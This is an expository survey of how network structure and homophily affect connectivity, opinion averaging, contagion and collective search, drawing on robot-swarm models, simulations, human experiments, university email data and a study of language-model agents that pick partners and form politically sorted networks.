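Connectivity maintenance builds the requirement to stay connected into the rule of motion. *Connectivity Preservation and Graph Stretching in Range-Only Swarm Dispersion* (Barel, 2026) does this for simple robots that are meant to spread out. They can measure the distance to each visible neighbour but not its direction, and they have no memory or means of communication. Each robot subtracts the distance to its farthest visible neighbour from its sensing range, then moves half of the remainder in a random direction.

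Take three robots in a row with a sensing range of 50. A is 30 from B, and B is 40 from C.

| Robot | Farthest visible neighbour | Remaining margin | Length of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 5 |

If A and B move directly apart, they end up 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 from each other. B and C end up at most 40 + 5 + 5 = 50 apart, exactly the limit. No link can break, whatever directions the robots pick, so a swarm that starts connected stays connected. The factor of one half is necessary because a robot must allow for its neighbour moving away at the same moment.

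This safety restricts how far the swarm can spread. Two robots exactly at the limit can never move again. If ten robots all start within range of one another, they must stay that way, so the swarm can never be wider than one sensing range. In simulations of ten robots with random starting positions, the final width was typically 1.65 sensing ranges if the robots began with many links and 3.6 if they began with few. A dense swarm would stay connected without many of its links, but the robots can't tell from distances alone which links are unnecessary.

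Robots that communicate can monitor the whole network's connectivity and drop unnecessary links. The usual measure is λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian. This matrix lists each agent's number of links on its diagonal and has −1 wherever two agents share a link. λ₂ is zero when the network is disconnected and above zero when it is connected. For the eight red and blue agents from the beginning, λ₂ is 2 when they are mixed around the table, 0.35 when only the bridge joins the two colours, and 0 when the bridge is removed. Unlike modularity, λ₂ therefore distinguishes connected communities from disconnected components.

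*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) builds on a method from 2013 in which robots form and dissolve individual links while the network as a whole stays connected. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats connectivity as a constraint on the robots' commands and tests this approach in simulation and on flying quadrotors. The drawback of this flexibility is that λ₂ depends on every link in the network, so no robot can work it out from its own neighbourhood alone.

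### What each repair costs

| | Keep some old links | Shared destination | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it guarantee one component? | No, but almost all nodes stayed connected in simulations | Not proved, but it worked in simulations | Yes, if the network starts connected |
| Can it rejoin separate pieces? | Yes, with a separate way to find random nodes | Yes, in simulations | Not reliably |
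| What must agents know? | The payoff, links and behaviour of a random node | The same moving reference point | The distance to the farthest visible neighbour |
| Main cost | Less cooperation if nodes keep too many links | Agents can get stuck behind obstacles | Dense groups cannot spread out |

The limit on movement gives the strongest guarantee, but only for links that already exist. A shared destination is more useful for a swarm that starts out scattered. Neither method applies directly to a peer-to-peer network, where nodes have no positions and break links by design.

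A comparable safeguard for such a network would let a node drop a contact only if both are linked to a third node, since a two-step route between them would remain. Nodes would have to take turns, because two nodes could otherwise cut both routes at once. In the eight-agent network, this rule would let agents drop any one link within a colour, but not the bridge. In SLAC, however, it would sometimes force a node to stay linked to a defector, and cooperation there depends on nodes being free to leave defectors.

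## What theory says about information flow between groups

Theorists study how mixed, clustered and split networks affect learning by holding the links fixed and letting only information move. The effect of a group boundary depends on what agents do with the information they receive. A few cross-group links can spread a piece of news to everyone within several steps, yet leave two groups in disagreement for a hundred rounds, and they may never spread a new habit from one group to the other.

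### Repeated averaging

In the simplest model of learning from contacts, each agent holds an opinion in the form of a number. In every round it replaces this number with the average of its contacts' opinions. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, trace the idea to the 1950s, but it usually goes by the name of DeGroot, who gave it its general form in 1974. The opinion of agent i in round t is

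bᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ bⱼ(t − 1)

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. An agent's weights add up to 1. Unlike the agents in bounded-confidence models, these agents never ignore a contact for being too different.

In a connected network, everyone's opinion converges to the same value, except in special cases where agents endlessly swap opinions. This value is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which an agent with ten links counts twice as much as one with five. So if homophily changes whom agents link to but not how many links they have, it affects only how long they take to agree.

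Suppose everyone in a red group starts at 1 and everyone in an equally large blue group starts at 0. Each agent gives a weight of 0.9 to its own group and 0.1 to the other. After one round the reds are at 0.9 and the blues at 0.1, and after two rounds they are at 0.82 and 0.18. The gap between the groups falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 because each round multiplies it by 0.8, the difference between the two weights.

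| Weight on own group | Weight on other group | Factor per round | Rounds until the gap is below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 114 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1,151 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

If agents weight all their contacts equally, this factor is the assortativity coefficient of the network. When cross-group links are already scarce, cutting them to a tenth makes agreement take about ten times as long. Agreement becomes impossible only when the last cross-group link is lost, but slow agreement can be hard to distinguish from none. With a cross-group weight of 0.001, 90% of the original gap remains after 50 rounds.

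### The second eigenvalue

The factor 0.8 is an eigenvalue. Some patterns of opinion keep their shape during a round of averaging and change only in size, and the eigenvalue of such a pattern is the factor by which its size changes. If everyone agrees, averaging changes nothing, so unanimity has an eigenvalue of 1, the highest possible. The second-largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern of disagreement that takes longest to fade.

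With two groups, that disagreement is the one between reds and blues. Differences within a group fade sooner because its members mostly listen to one another, so after a few rounds little remains except the gap between the groups. In a network of two components this gap never shrinks, and the second eigenvalue is also 1. (This is not the λ₂ that robots use to monitor their connectivity, which comes from a different matrix.)

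Calculating this eigenvalue for a large network would normally require a list of every link. Golub and Jackson proved that in large random networks it is enough to know what share of each group's links goes to each other group. They call the second-largest eigenvalue of this much smaller table spectral homophily, h. For groups of equal size with the same bias, it equals the index (H − w) / (1 − w) that economists use for homophily. The number of rounds that n agents need to reach consensus is roughly

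log n / log(1/h)

and the true number is within a factor of two of this estimate. For 1,000 agents, the formula gives 31 rounds at h = 0.8 and 342 at h = 0.98. These numbers are higher than those in the table because Golub and Jackson use a stricter standard, under which even one agent's starting opinion must have spread through the population.

The number of links per agent does not appear in the formula. If all agents double their contacts but keep the same proportions, each group has the same influence on them as before. More contact therefore brings two groups together faster only if a larger share of it crosses between them.

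This shortcut works only if agents have many links and members of the same group have a similar mix of contacts. The eight agents from the beginning, four reds and four blues joined by one bridge, meet neither condition. Based on their assortativity of 0.85, we would expect the gap to fall below a tenth in 14 rounds. The actual second eigenvalue is 0.89, and the gap takes 20 rounds to fall that far, because only one red agent hears from the blues directly.

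### Decisions made before agreement

Slow convergence to the right answer can do harm if a population has to decide in the meantime. Golub and Jackson study a population that votes on a factual question after some rounds of averaging. Suppose 60% of agents belong to a majority group, and evidence has spread unevenly, so 40% of the majority and 80% of the minority start with the correct answer. Then 56% of all agents are correct at the start, and an immediate vote gives the right result.

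Now suppose the agents talk before they vote. Majority agents give the minority 8% of their weight, and minority agents give the majority 12%, so h is again 0.8. Opinions are on a scale where 1 is the correct answer, and agents vote for it only if their opinion is above 0.5. After one round of discussion, nearly everyone in the majority has an opinion of about 0.43, and the whole majority votes for the wrong answer. A short discussion can therefore be worse than none, because the majority's opinion doesn't rise above 0.5 until the fifth round, or the 49th if the cross-group weights are a tenth as large.

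Golub and Jackson open with polls on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republican respondents and 9% of Democrats believed that it did. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%. The gap had narrowed by only four points, which fits slow averaging between two groups. But averaging alone would have raised the Democrats' figure, which instead fell, so something other than conversation between the parties must have changed people's minds.

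Two changes to the model prevent agreement altogether. Golub and Jackson also consider agents who keep giving some weight to their own starting opinion. If α is the weight on contacts and 1 − α the weight on the starting opinion, the gap between two equal groups settles at

(1 − α) / (1 − αh)

of its original size. With α = 0.9, a tenth of the gap remains in a mixed network, 36% at h = 0.8 and 85% at h = 0.98. Homophily then determines how much disagreement lasts, and not just how long it takes to fade.

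The other change is to make beliefs yes or no. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews models in which each agent adopts the belief of most of its contacts, and reports that populations often settle with both beliefs still present. If all reds believe yes, all blues believe no, and each agent has 90% of its contacts in its own group, no agent changes its belief, because the other 10% can't form a majority. That 10% would have an effect if agents averaged their contacts' beliefs instead.

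### News that needs only one contact

Someone who hears about a fire or a job opening once knows about it, however many friends have not heard. In this simple spread, or simple contagion, the time it takes to reach an agent depends on the shortest path to that agent. Golub and Jackson show that in large random networks the average shortest path is close to

log n / log d

where d is the average number of links per agent, if all groups have the same average. An agent reaches d others in one step, about d² in two steps and so on, until few new agents are left. Homophily changes which agents the news reaches first but hardly changes how many.

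In an example network, 1,000 agents form two equal groups, each agent has 20 links, and 1% of links cross between the groups. One agent has some news and tells all its contacts, who then tell theirs. After one step about 20 others know, nearly all in the same group. Together they have about four links to the other group, so the news usually crosses at the second step. By a rough count it reaches almost everyone by the fourth step, compared with the third in a fully mixed network. Averaging in the same network would take 114 rounds to reduce the gap between the groups to a tenth of its original size. News spreads faster because a single message from the other group is enough to pass it on, while a single message has very little weight in an average.

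This result holds only when links between groups are reasonably common compared with links inside them, so it does not cover two large communities joined by a single bridge.

Having few links between groups matters even more when agents don't pass on everything they hear. In Golub and Jackson's treatment, if agents tell each contact with a probability of 0.1, news spreads as it would if nine-tenths of the links were missing. In the example, that leaves about ten of the 100 cross-group links, which is usually enough for the news to cross. If there were only one link, the news would cross it only one time in ten. This helps reconcile Golub and Jackson's result with research on epidemics, in which a disease can stay confined to the community where it started.

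### Habits that need several contacts

People may take up a new practice, or believe a surprising claim, only after several of their contacts have done so. According to Zollman's review, Centola and Macy set out this process, called complex contagion, in 2007. A connected network may be no better than a split one at spreading practices or claims this way. Suppose agents adopt a habit once two of their contacts have it. In the eight-agent network, any two red adopters will convert the other two reds, but the habit stops there because the blue agent on the bridge has only one red contact.

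Tight groups help a habit get started when agents adopt it only after two of their contacts have. In a star-shaped network, where everyone is linked only to a central agent, simple news spreads efficiently, but such a habit cannot spread beyond the centre because nobody else has two contacts. The habit therefore needs links within groups to take hold and links between groups to spread from one to another, and agents with a limited number of links have to divide them between the two.

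In *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) worked out how divided a network should be to spread information best in a simple case. They simulated 131,056 agents in two equal communities, A and B, with an average of 20 links each. An agent adopts once about 40% of its contacts have adopted, and never reverts. All the initial adopters, or seeds, are in A. The share of links that cross communities, μ, runs from near 0 for almost complete separation to 0.5 for no communities.

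If seeds make up 17% of the population, they make up 34% of A. The table covers agents with exactly 20 contacts, who need eight adopting contacts, and gives the proportion who would have that many by chance.

| Cross-group share μ | Non-seeds in A with enough adopting contacts at the start | Agents in B with enough, once all of A has adopted | Where the habit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.04% | A only |
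| 22% | 13% | 5% | A and B |
| 50% | 1% | 87% | Neither |

Each new adopter brings others closer to their threshold, so a small group of early adopters can be enough to convert a whole community. At μ = 10%, A adopts easily, but hardly anyone in B has enough contacts in A to start adopting. At 50%, B would follow A almost at once, but the seeds' influence is spread so thinly over both communities that A never adopts. An intermediate share lets the habit spread through A and then to B.

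The range of μ, the share of links that run between communities, that lets the habit spread widely depends on the number of seeds. With 10% of the population as seeds, the habit hardly spreads. With 13%, it can fill A if A is separate enough from B, but it never spreads to B. With 17%, it fills both communities at intermediate values of μ. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the fewest seeds are needed at μ ≈ 0.2175. The modularity, 0.5 − μ, is then about 0.28, a little over half the maximum for two communities. The communities are still far from isolated at this optimum, since more than one link in five runs between them.

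With enough seeds, the habit would spread through a network without communities. Separation then offers no advantage, and the only requirement is a sufficient number of bridges. The position of the seeds matters as well. The probability that a given contact of an agent in A has adopted is

(1 − μ)ρₐ + μρᵦ

where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the shares of adopters in the two communities. If these shares are equal at the start, μ cancels out, and on average the communities make no difference. The benefit comes from concentrating the early adopters among agents who are closely linked to one another.

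No single modularity is best in every case. The optimal share of cross-group links rises with the average number of contacts, although Nematzadeh and colleagues found the same general pattern with more communities and with more varied networks. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2019) showed that an intermediate modularity also gives the fastest spread. That modularity depends on the number of seeds and on how much of the population the habit is meant to reach. For a false rumour, the best network is one that limits its spread.

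### How separation can help a search

The cases so far involve spreading information that some agents already have. Separation between groups has a different advantage when a population still has to find a good answer, because agents who agree too early may stop looking.

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) simulated an organization of 280 people in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, the working paper behind their 2010 article. Each person holds beliefs on 100 questions, and about a third of these beliefs are correct at the start. In every round, people look at the contacts who perform better than they do and, on each question, adopt the majority view among these contacts with a probability of 0.3. People can see who performs better but not which beliefs are responsible, so they copy mistakes along with correct answers.

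In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, everyone started with six links, almost all within small subgroups. The researchers then replaced a share of these links with random ones to other subgroups and ran each version 100 times. People learned fastest when all links were random, but they soon held the same beliefs, including some wrong ones. Because they could only copy each other, they could not recover a correct answer that everyone had dropped. With about 10% random links, learning was slower but the final result was the best. Subgroups settled on different answers, so a correct answer that one subgroup had lost could return from another. Without random links, the subgroups were nearly isolated, and learning was slowest and least successful.

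*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) makes a similar argument about scientists who choose what to test. Four researchers must decide between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favour it try it, and both happen to get results that have a probability of 0.6 if it is worse and 0.4 if it is better.

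If all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again. Work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56, and she would have run another trial that might have corrected the error.

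Zollman simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. Researchers in a ring, who saw only the results of two neighbours, found the better method more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. In the fully connected groups, a run of unlucky results reached everyone at once, whereas in the ring some researchers usually kept working on the better method.

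*Beliefs and Social Networks* cites a 2007 study by Lazer and Friedman as one of many that find diversity helps a group search a large space of possible solutions. In a difficult search, many solutions are better than all similar ones but still far from the best. A group that settles on one of these too soon may never try the rest.

### When the advantage disappears

These results do not all support tight communities. When Zollman compared every possible network of up to six researchers, the most reliable ones had few links and little clustering. In four of the five best six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group. What helped was that each researcher saw few results. Homophily usually has a different effect, since it surrounds agents with contacts who are also in touch with one another. (In the laboratory, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*,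 found that clustering encouraged groups to gather varied information but discouraged varied theories.)

The advantage of limited communication also depends on the problem being hard. In Zollman's simulations the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With 1,000 trials per round, a researcher testing the new method would get a misleading result, fewer than 500 successes, in about 46% of rounds. If the new method worked 53% of the time, this would happen in only about 3% of rounds.

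Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with such changes. For six researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points at a success rate of 51% and was effectively gone at 53%. It also shrank when researchers collected more data per round or the group was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, almost a hundred times as many as the fully connected group's 20.

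Which network performs best also depends on how agents choose what to test. In Zollman's model, a researcher who comes to doubt the new method stops testing it. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a 2015 model in which agents sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring performs better when they do this rarely, but the fully connected network performs better when they do it often, because new evidence keeps arriving and everybody can use it. Connected networks also did better in another model where some agents pushed a particular conclusion.

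The same applies to the organization that Fang and colleagues simulated. Its members could not come up with new answers, so lost variety never returned. Isolation would presumably be less valuable if they sometimes tried out new beliefs of their own.

Individuals left to themselves may still explore too little, because whoever tries an unpromising option bears the risk alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Zollman's later review therefore treats sparse networks as one of several ways to maintain diversity, along with stubborn initial opinions and a bias towards evidence that confirms them. All of these delay agreement, and some can leave a population polarized.

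Rosenstock and colleagues advise against reducing communication as a general policy, because a community would first have to know that its options are nearly equal, which is usually what it is trying to find out. They recommend collecting more data or involving more researchers. If neither is possible, they recommend having some researchers keep testing options that currently look worse.

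## Experiments and field records with people

When two friends share a habit, it is hard to tell whether one picked it up from the other or they became friends because they already had it in common. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people similar contacts and others mixed ones. The two groups then differ on average only in their contacts, so a later difference in behaviour comes from those contacts. To learn how links form, researchers let people choose their own partners or track whom they write to over time.

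### Similar and mixed contacts

*Experimenting with Buddies* (van der Leij, 2011) describes two experiments that the sociologist Damon Centola ran on a health and fitness website. Centola gave each member six "health buddies", whose profiles and activities the member could see. Members learned about a new activity only when a buddy took it up, so it could spread only along the links Centola had set.

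In the first experiment, registration for a health forum spread further in clustered networks than in random ones, as theory predicts for behaviors that people adopt only after several of their contacts have.

The second experiment, in 2011, tested homophily. Every network had the same pattern of links, and Centola varied only who occupied which position. In some networks buddies were similar in gender, age and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and in the others they were a random mix. A dummy participant then started an online diet diary. *Diffusing Health Innovations*, a summary by Centola's Network Dynamics Group, says that the experiment ran in ten independent communities. There were 710 participants, or about 71 per community.

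People in the matched networks were three times as likely to adopt the diary, according to Live Science's *Healthy Habits Are Most Contagious Among Similar Friends*. The website Crosswalk reports that after seven weeks more than 12% of obese participants in the matched networks had signed up, compared with none in the mixed networks. This is surprising because the dummy participant was not obese. Earlier work had suggested that homophily would confine a new habit to the people who started it, but van der Leij notes that this never happened.

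In most models, stronger homophily also means fewer links between groups, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects the spread. Centola kept the pattern of links fixed, so the difference must come from similarity itself, probably because people are more willing to copy someone like themselves. But because the links were fixed, the experiment does not show what happens when homophily reduces the number of links between groups.

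The participants had already joined a fitness programme, most were women, and a smaller share were obese than in the general population. Ray Browning, a physiologist who was not involved, told Live Science that a diary is also easier to take up than hard exercise, and that the experiment was probably a best case. The experiment also defined similarity narrowly. *Health-based homophily in public housing developments* notes that people in such online studies see only a few of their contacts' traits and cannot talk to them.

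### Agreement and difference among 36 students

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) varied the links between groups. They seated 36 students at computers and linked them in six groups of six. Everyone was linked to everyone else in their group, and five further links joined the groups in a chain. Thirty of the players therefore had no contact outside their own group.

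Judd and colleagues then rewired each link inside a group with a given probability, moving one of its ends to a random player. With no rewiring, 5 of the 95 links connect different groups. The average rises to about 13 at a probability of 0.1, about 20 at 0.2, and about 82 at 1, which is roughly what chance would give. They used six probabilities and three networks for each.

The students played two games on each of the 18 networks. Every player picked a colour, could change it at any time, and saw only the colours of direct contacts. In the consensus game, all 36 players had to choose the same colour out of nine. In the colouring game, every player had to choose a different colour from all of their contacts. Each player earned two dollars if the whole network succeeded within three minutes, and nothing otherwise.

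Players solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games. Consensus took longer at link-rewiring probabilities of 0 to 0.2 than at 0.4 to 1, while colouring took longer at the higher probabilities.

In the consensus game, each group quickly agreed on a colour and then resisted switching to another group's. A player who links two groups sees five contacts with their own group's colour and at most two with another, so following the majority preserves the group's colour. The only failure was in a network without rewiring. Nearly everyone had chosen blue, but one group had chosen orange. That group eventually switched to blue, but by then orange had started to spread through the rest of the network, and most players were orange when time ran out.

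In the colouring game, a tight group can solve most of the problem by itself, because only its few links to other groups can disrupt its solution. Part of the difference may also come from the number of colours, since players received only as many as their network required. A fully linked group of six needs six colours, but a thoroughly rewired network usually needs fewer, so players in rewired networks had less choice.

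Simulated players who always picked the colour with the fewest conflicts showed the same two trends. The opposite effects therefore seem to come from the tasks and the links, without requiring anything peculiar to human reasoning. More cross-group links help a population whose members have to agree, but can hinder one whose members have to differ, as neighbouring radio transmitters do in their frequencies.

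The students also changed positions at random between games, which let Judd and colleagues separate the effect of the person from that of the position. Some people influenced the outcome more than others whatever their position, while the number of contacts made little difference. In the consensus game, players who stuck to a colour unpopular among their contacts had less influence.

### Inventing a remedy in groups of six

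The solution was easy to recognize in both of these studies. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, gave people something to discover. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes the task, in which 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, combined six ingredients into a virtual cure for a virus. The best cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B. Members of fully connected groups could see everyone else's solutions, while members of partly connected groups could see only those from their own subset.

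No members of fully connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with 58% of members of partly connected groups, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). The 58% may count groups instead of people, since seven successful groups out of 12 would give the same figure if the 24 groups were split evenly between the conditions. Either way, the sample is best counted as 24 groups, because people who copy each other do not succeed or fail independently.

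Derex and Boyd attribute the result to variety, since partly connected groups produced a wider range of solutions. If everyone can see the first good solution, all six may start improving it and leave nobody working on the other discovery. Fang and colleagues found the same effect in their simulated organization. As in that simulation, the task rewards variety, because the best cures need both A and B. A problem with a single path to the answer might favour the fully connected group.

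Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the links caused the differences in these experiments, but six students are not a good model of a society. One person with an unusual idea is a sixth of the group, and a subset is too small to have communities of its own. A three-minute game is also too short to show whether two groups that disagree would eventually come together or lose interest in each other. And because the researchers fixed the links, nobody could leave a contact they disagreed with, which is how networks fragment in most of the models.

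### When people choose their own partners

Centola and van de Rijt (2014), in *Choosing your network*, let members of an online fitness programme choose their own contacts. They placed 432 people in six networks of 72 and gave each person six random contacts. For five weeks, members could swap these contacts for anyone else in their network. They saw ten traits of each candidate, from age to favourite exercise, but not who was linked to whom, so they could not choose someone for being popular. They also did not meet through friends or in places where similar people already gathered.

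The active members chose partners almost entirely by similarity in gender, age and BMI. They ignored fitness levels and exercise habits, although they had joined a programme meant to improve both. This is good evidence that some people prefer similar partners even when everyone is equally easy to reach. It is less clear how common the preference is, because a small core of members produced most of the activity.

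Centola had matched buddies on the same traits, gender, age and BMI, in 2011. When active members chose their own contacts, they therefore moved towards the kind of network in which the diet diary had spread best. Centola and van de Rijt still regard these choices as a loss, because they limited members' access to new health information. Choosing similar contacts could have both effects, since a similar contact may be more persuasive but have less new information to offer.

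People can also sort themselves without preferring their own kind. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment with four types of participant, defined by high or low starting resources and high or low productivity. Some participants had assigned partners, and others could choose. Letting participants choose made the odds of a same-type pair about five times as high, and same-type pairs stayed together nearly three rounds longer than others. Yet participants got their first choice in only 45% of rounds.

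Suppose there are two people of each of the four types, and all eight rank the types in the same order. The two people of the top-ranked type pair up, then the two of the next type, and so on. Everyone ends up with a partner of their own type, although nobody sought similarity itself and six of the eight did not get their first choice. Centola and van de Rijt warn that this kind of exclusion can look like homophily in friendship, dating and scientific collaboration.

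People do not share a common ranking of political labels. *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members* (Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed, 2023) reports a web experiment with 1,073 participants, in which linked participants could play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When participants knew each other's party, they favoured their own in the early rounds, and the network became segregated by party.

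Both effects were weaker when participants could see how others had treated members of each party. People seem to have relied on party partly because they did not know whom they could trust. The result also shows that the degree of segregation depends on what people can find out about a stranger before they choose, not only on there being two camps.

Homophily can also affect some choices more than others. In another large web experiment, *Homophily and Segregation in Cooperative Networks* found that homophily guided which new links participants formed, which made the network more clustered.

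### Preference and opportunity in university email

Outside the laboratory, people have both preferences and unequal opportunities to meet. In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, Kossinets and Watts (2009) tried to separate these two influences using the email records of 30,396 students and staff at a large American university. The records covered 270 days and about 7.2 million messages with a single recipient, but not their content. Two people counted as linked if each had written to the other within the past 60 days.

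Kossinets and Watts scored every pair of people from 0 to 6 by how many of six attributes they shared: gender, age, status at the university, academic field, year, and whether they came from the United States. Course lists showed only who took classes together, so they also used bulk email to identify shared groups. Two people counted as sharing a group if they received at least 140 of the same bulk messages in a semester, which put them in the top 1% of pairs.

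For each day, they then identified which unlinked pairs formed a link and calculated how much more likely similar pairs were to do so. To remove the effect of opportunity, they repeated the calculation for pairs who were equally close to begin with. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which each additional shared attribute multiplies the odds of a new link.

| Pairs compared | Odds ratio per shared attribute | Six shared attributes compared with none |
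|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.89 | 46 times the odds |
| Five or more steps apart | 2.02 | 68 times |
| Four steps apart | 1.64 | 19 times |
| Three steps apart | 1.34 | 6 times |
| Have a contact in common | 1.26 | 4 times |
| Share a group | 1.03 | 1.2 times |
| Have a contact in common and share a group | 1.06 | 1.4 times |

Similarity appears to have a very strong effect among all pairs, but it has hardly any among pairs who share a group. On the logarithmic scale used in such regressions, the effect is 96% smaller for pairs who share a group than for all pairs, and 63% smaller for pairs with a contact in common. These percentages cannot be added to divide homophily into parts, because many pairs have both a group and a contact in common. Pairs in the same group varied in similarity even more than other pairs did, so a lack of choice does not explain the weak effect within groups.

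Asikainen and colleagues assumed that people are as biased about friends of friends as about strangers, while Bramoullé and colleagues assumed that they are not biased about them at all. The email records fall between these assumptions. The odds ratio for friends of friends is 1.26, well below the 2.02 for distant pairs but clearly above 1, which would mean no bias.

Shared groups and contacts may themselves result from preference if people join groups to meet others like themselves. Kossinets and Watts therefore examined how pairs became close. Pairs that shared all six attributes were 14 times as likely to gain a shared contact as pairs that shared none. The ratio fell to about three for pairs already three steps apart, and the difference disappeared for pairs that shared a group.

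Similarity had a more lasting effect on who joined the same groups. Even among pairs who had shared a group in autumn, each common attribute raised the odds of sharing one in spring by 26%. But a student's field and year largely determine which courses they take, so the effect may not reflect a preference for similar people.

About 60% of new links joined people with a contact in common, and about 30% joined people who shared a group; some did both. Kossinets and Watts suggest that even a weak preference for similar people can grow into strong homophily over many rounds of such meetings. They left this to be tested in simulations. In Asikainen and colleagues' model, triadic closure amplified a moderate preference much more than a weak one.

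Sorting can also be quick. In *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*, Kempnich, Wölfer and colleagues followed two cohorts of new university students and found that they segregated themselves on about two-thirds of 16 traits within one term.

In many of the models, networks become sorted because agents cut links to those unlike themselves, but this played little part in the email network. A link between people with nothing in common was only about 1.2 times as likely to lapse as one between people who matched on all six attributes. In the earlier model with two equal groups and random replacements, that ratio would produce an assortativity of only 0.09. Cutting links may matter more where people disagree openly. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* identifies it as a cause of political sorting on that platform.

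The balance may also differ for other traits. The university's records did not include race or economic status, on which preferences could be stronger. A more recent review, *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), calls exposure a primary driver of homophily but concludes that people also tend to choose similar partners when diverse ones are available.

Despite its homophily, the email network stayed largely connected. Its largest component always contained at least 93.7% of the population, and its members were typically four or five steps apart. Kossinets and Watts suggest that a small number of links between distant people held it together, and that people also had to write to colleagues unlike themselves to do their jobs.

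## Experiments in which language-model agents choose their partners

In the simulations described so far, even those in which language-model agents debated gun control, a formula or fixed rule determined which links broke and which formed. Language-model agents can also choose their own partners. A prompt describes the possible partners, and the model replies with its picks. No parameter then sets how much similarity counts, so researchers have to infer this from the choices. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as such a parameter would.

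### Newcomers who know one trait

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, let language models grow networks one agent at a time:

1. Four agents start out linked to one another, two with each value of a trait, such as two liberals and two conservatives.
2. A new agent arrives. Its prompt says that it is joining a growing social network and states its own trait.
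3. The prompt lists 50 random members, with an ID, a number of links and a trait for each.
4. The model returns the IDs of exactly three members, and the new agent links to them.

This continues until the network has 350 agents and 1,044 links. Each query is independent, so the model remembers nothing of earlier choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested one two-valued trait at a time on four models, which took more than a million queries. When the prompt gave only the candidates' numbers of links, the models mostly picked the best-connected ones, and assortativity was close to 0. Adding a trait raised it, often to very high values:

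| Trait | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Age (under or over 30) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Religious practice | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Ethnicity (Western or not) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Social class | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Education (degree or none) | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
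| Gender | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Of these 28 values, 19 are above the 0.621 that Newman called strongly assortative.

The assortativity values for political orientation are close to the maximum the procedure allows. The four founders have four cross-group links among them. The first newcomer in each group finds only two members of its own group, so at least one of its three links has to cross. A finished network therefore has at least six cross-group links, which limits assortativity to about 0.99 if the groups are equally large. GPT-4o mini's 0.98 corresponds to about 11 cross-group links, so its agents linked to the other group by choice only about five times in more than a thousand decisions.

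The network still cannot split, for the same reason as in the growth models with preferential attachment. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert write that political and religious traits fragment the collective, but they observed communities that were still connected to one another. With GPT-4o mini, the average path grew from 2.50 links without traits to 3.30 with political orientation, so news could still cross the network within a few steps.

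The clustering coefficient fell from 0.47 without traits to 0.22 with them. Without traits, nearly all newcomers link to the same few popular agents, who are also linked to one another, which creates many triangles. Newcomers who care about politics pass over some of these agents, so fewer triangles form.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert chose simple ones without step-by-step reasoning to keep costs down. The models sometimes returned an ID that was not on the list, and if repeated attempts failed, the researchers substituted the closest match. Language models can also favour some random IDs over others, and the experiment did not control for this. But these problems would mostly add noise and are very unlikely to produce an assortativity of 0.98.

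### When both groups prefer the same partners

A single coefficient can hide large differences between groups. Averaged over the four models, about 45% of links in the gender networks ran from a female newcomer to a female member, and about 25% from a male newcomer to a male member. If half of the newcomers were of each gender, female newcomers chose women about 90% of the time, while male newcomers chose men only half of the time, as random choice would give. Nearly all of the gender homophily therefore came from female agents.

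Women also gained more links overall, averaging 7.4 compared with 4.5 for men. Agents without a degree linked to graduates more often than graduates linked to them, and non-practising agents linked to religious ones more often than the reverse.

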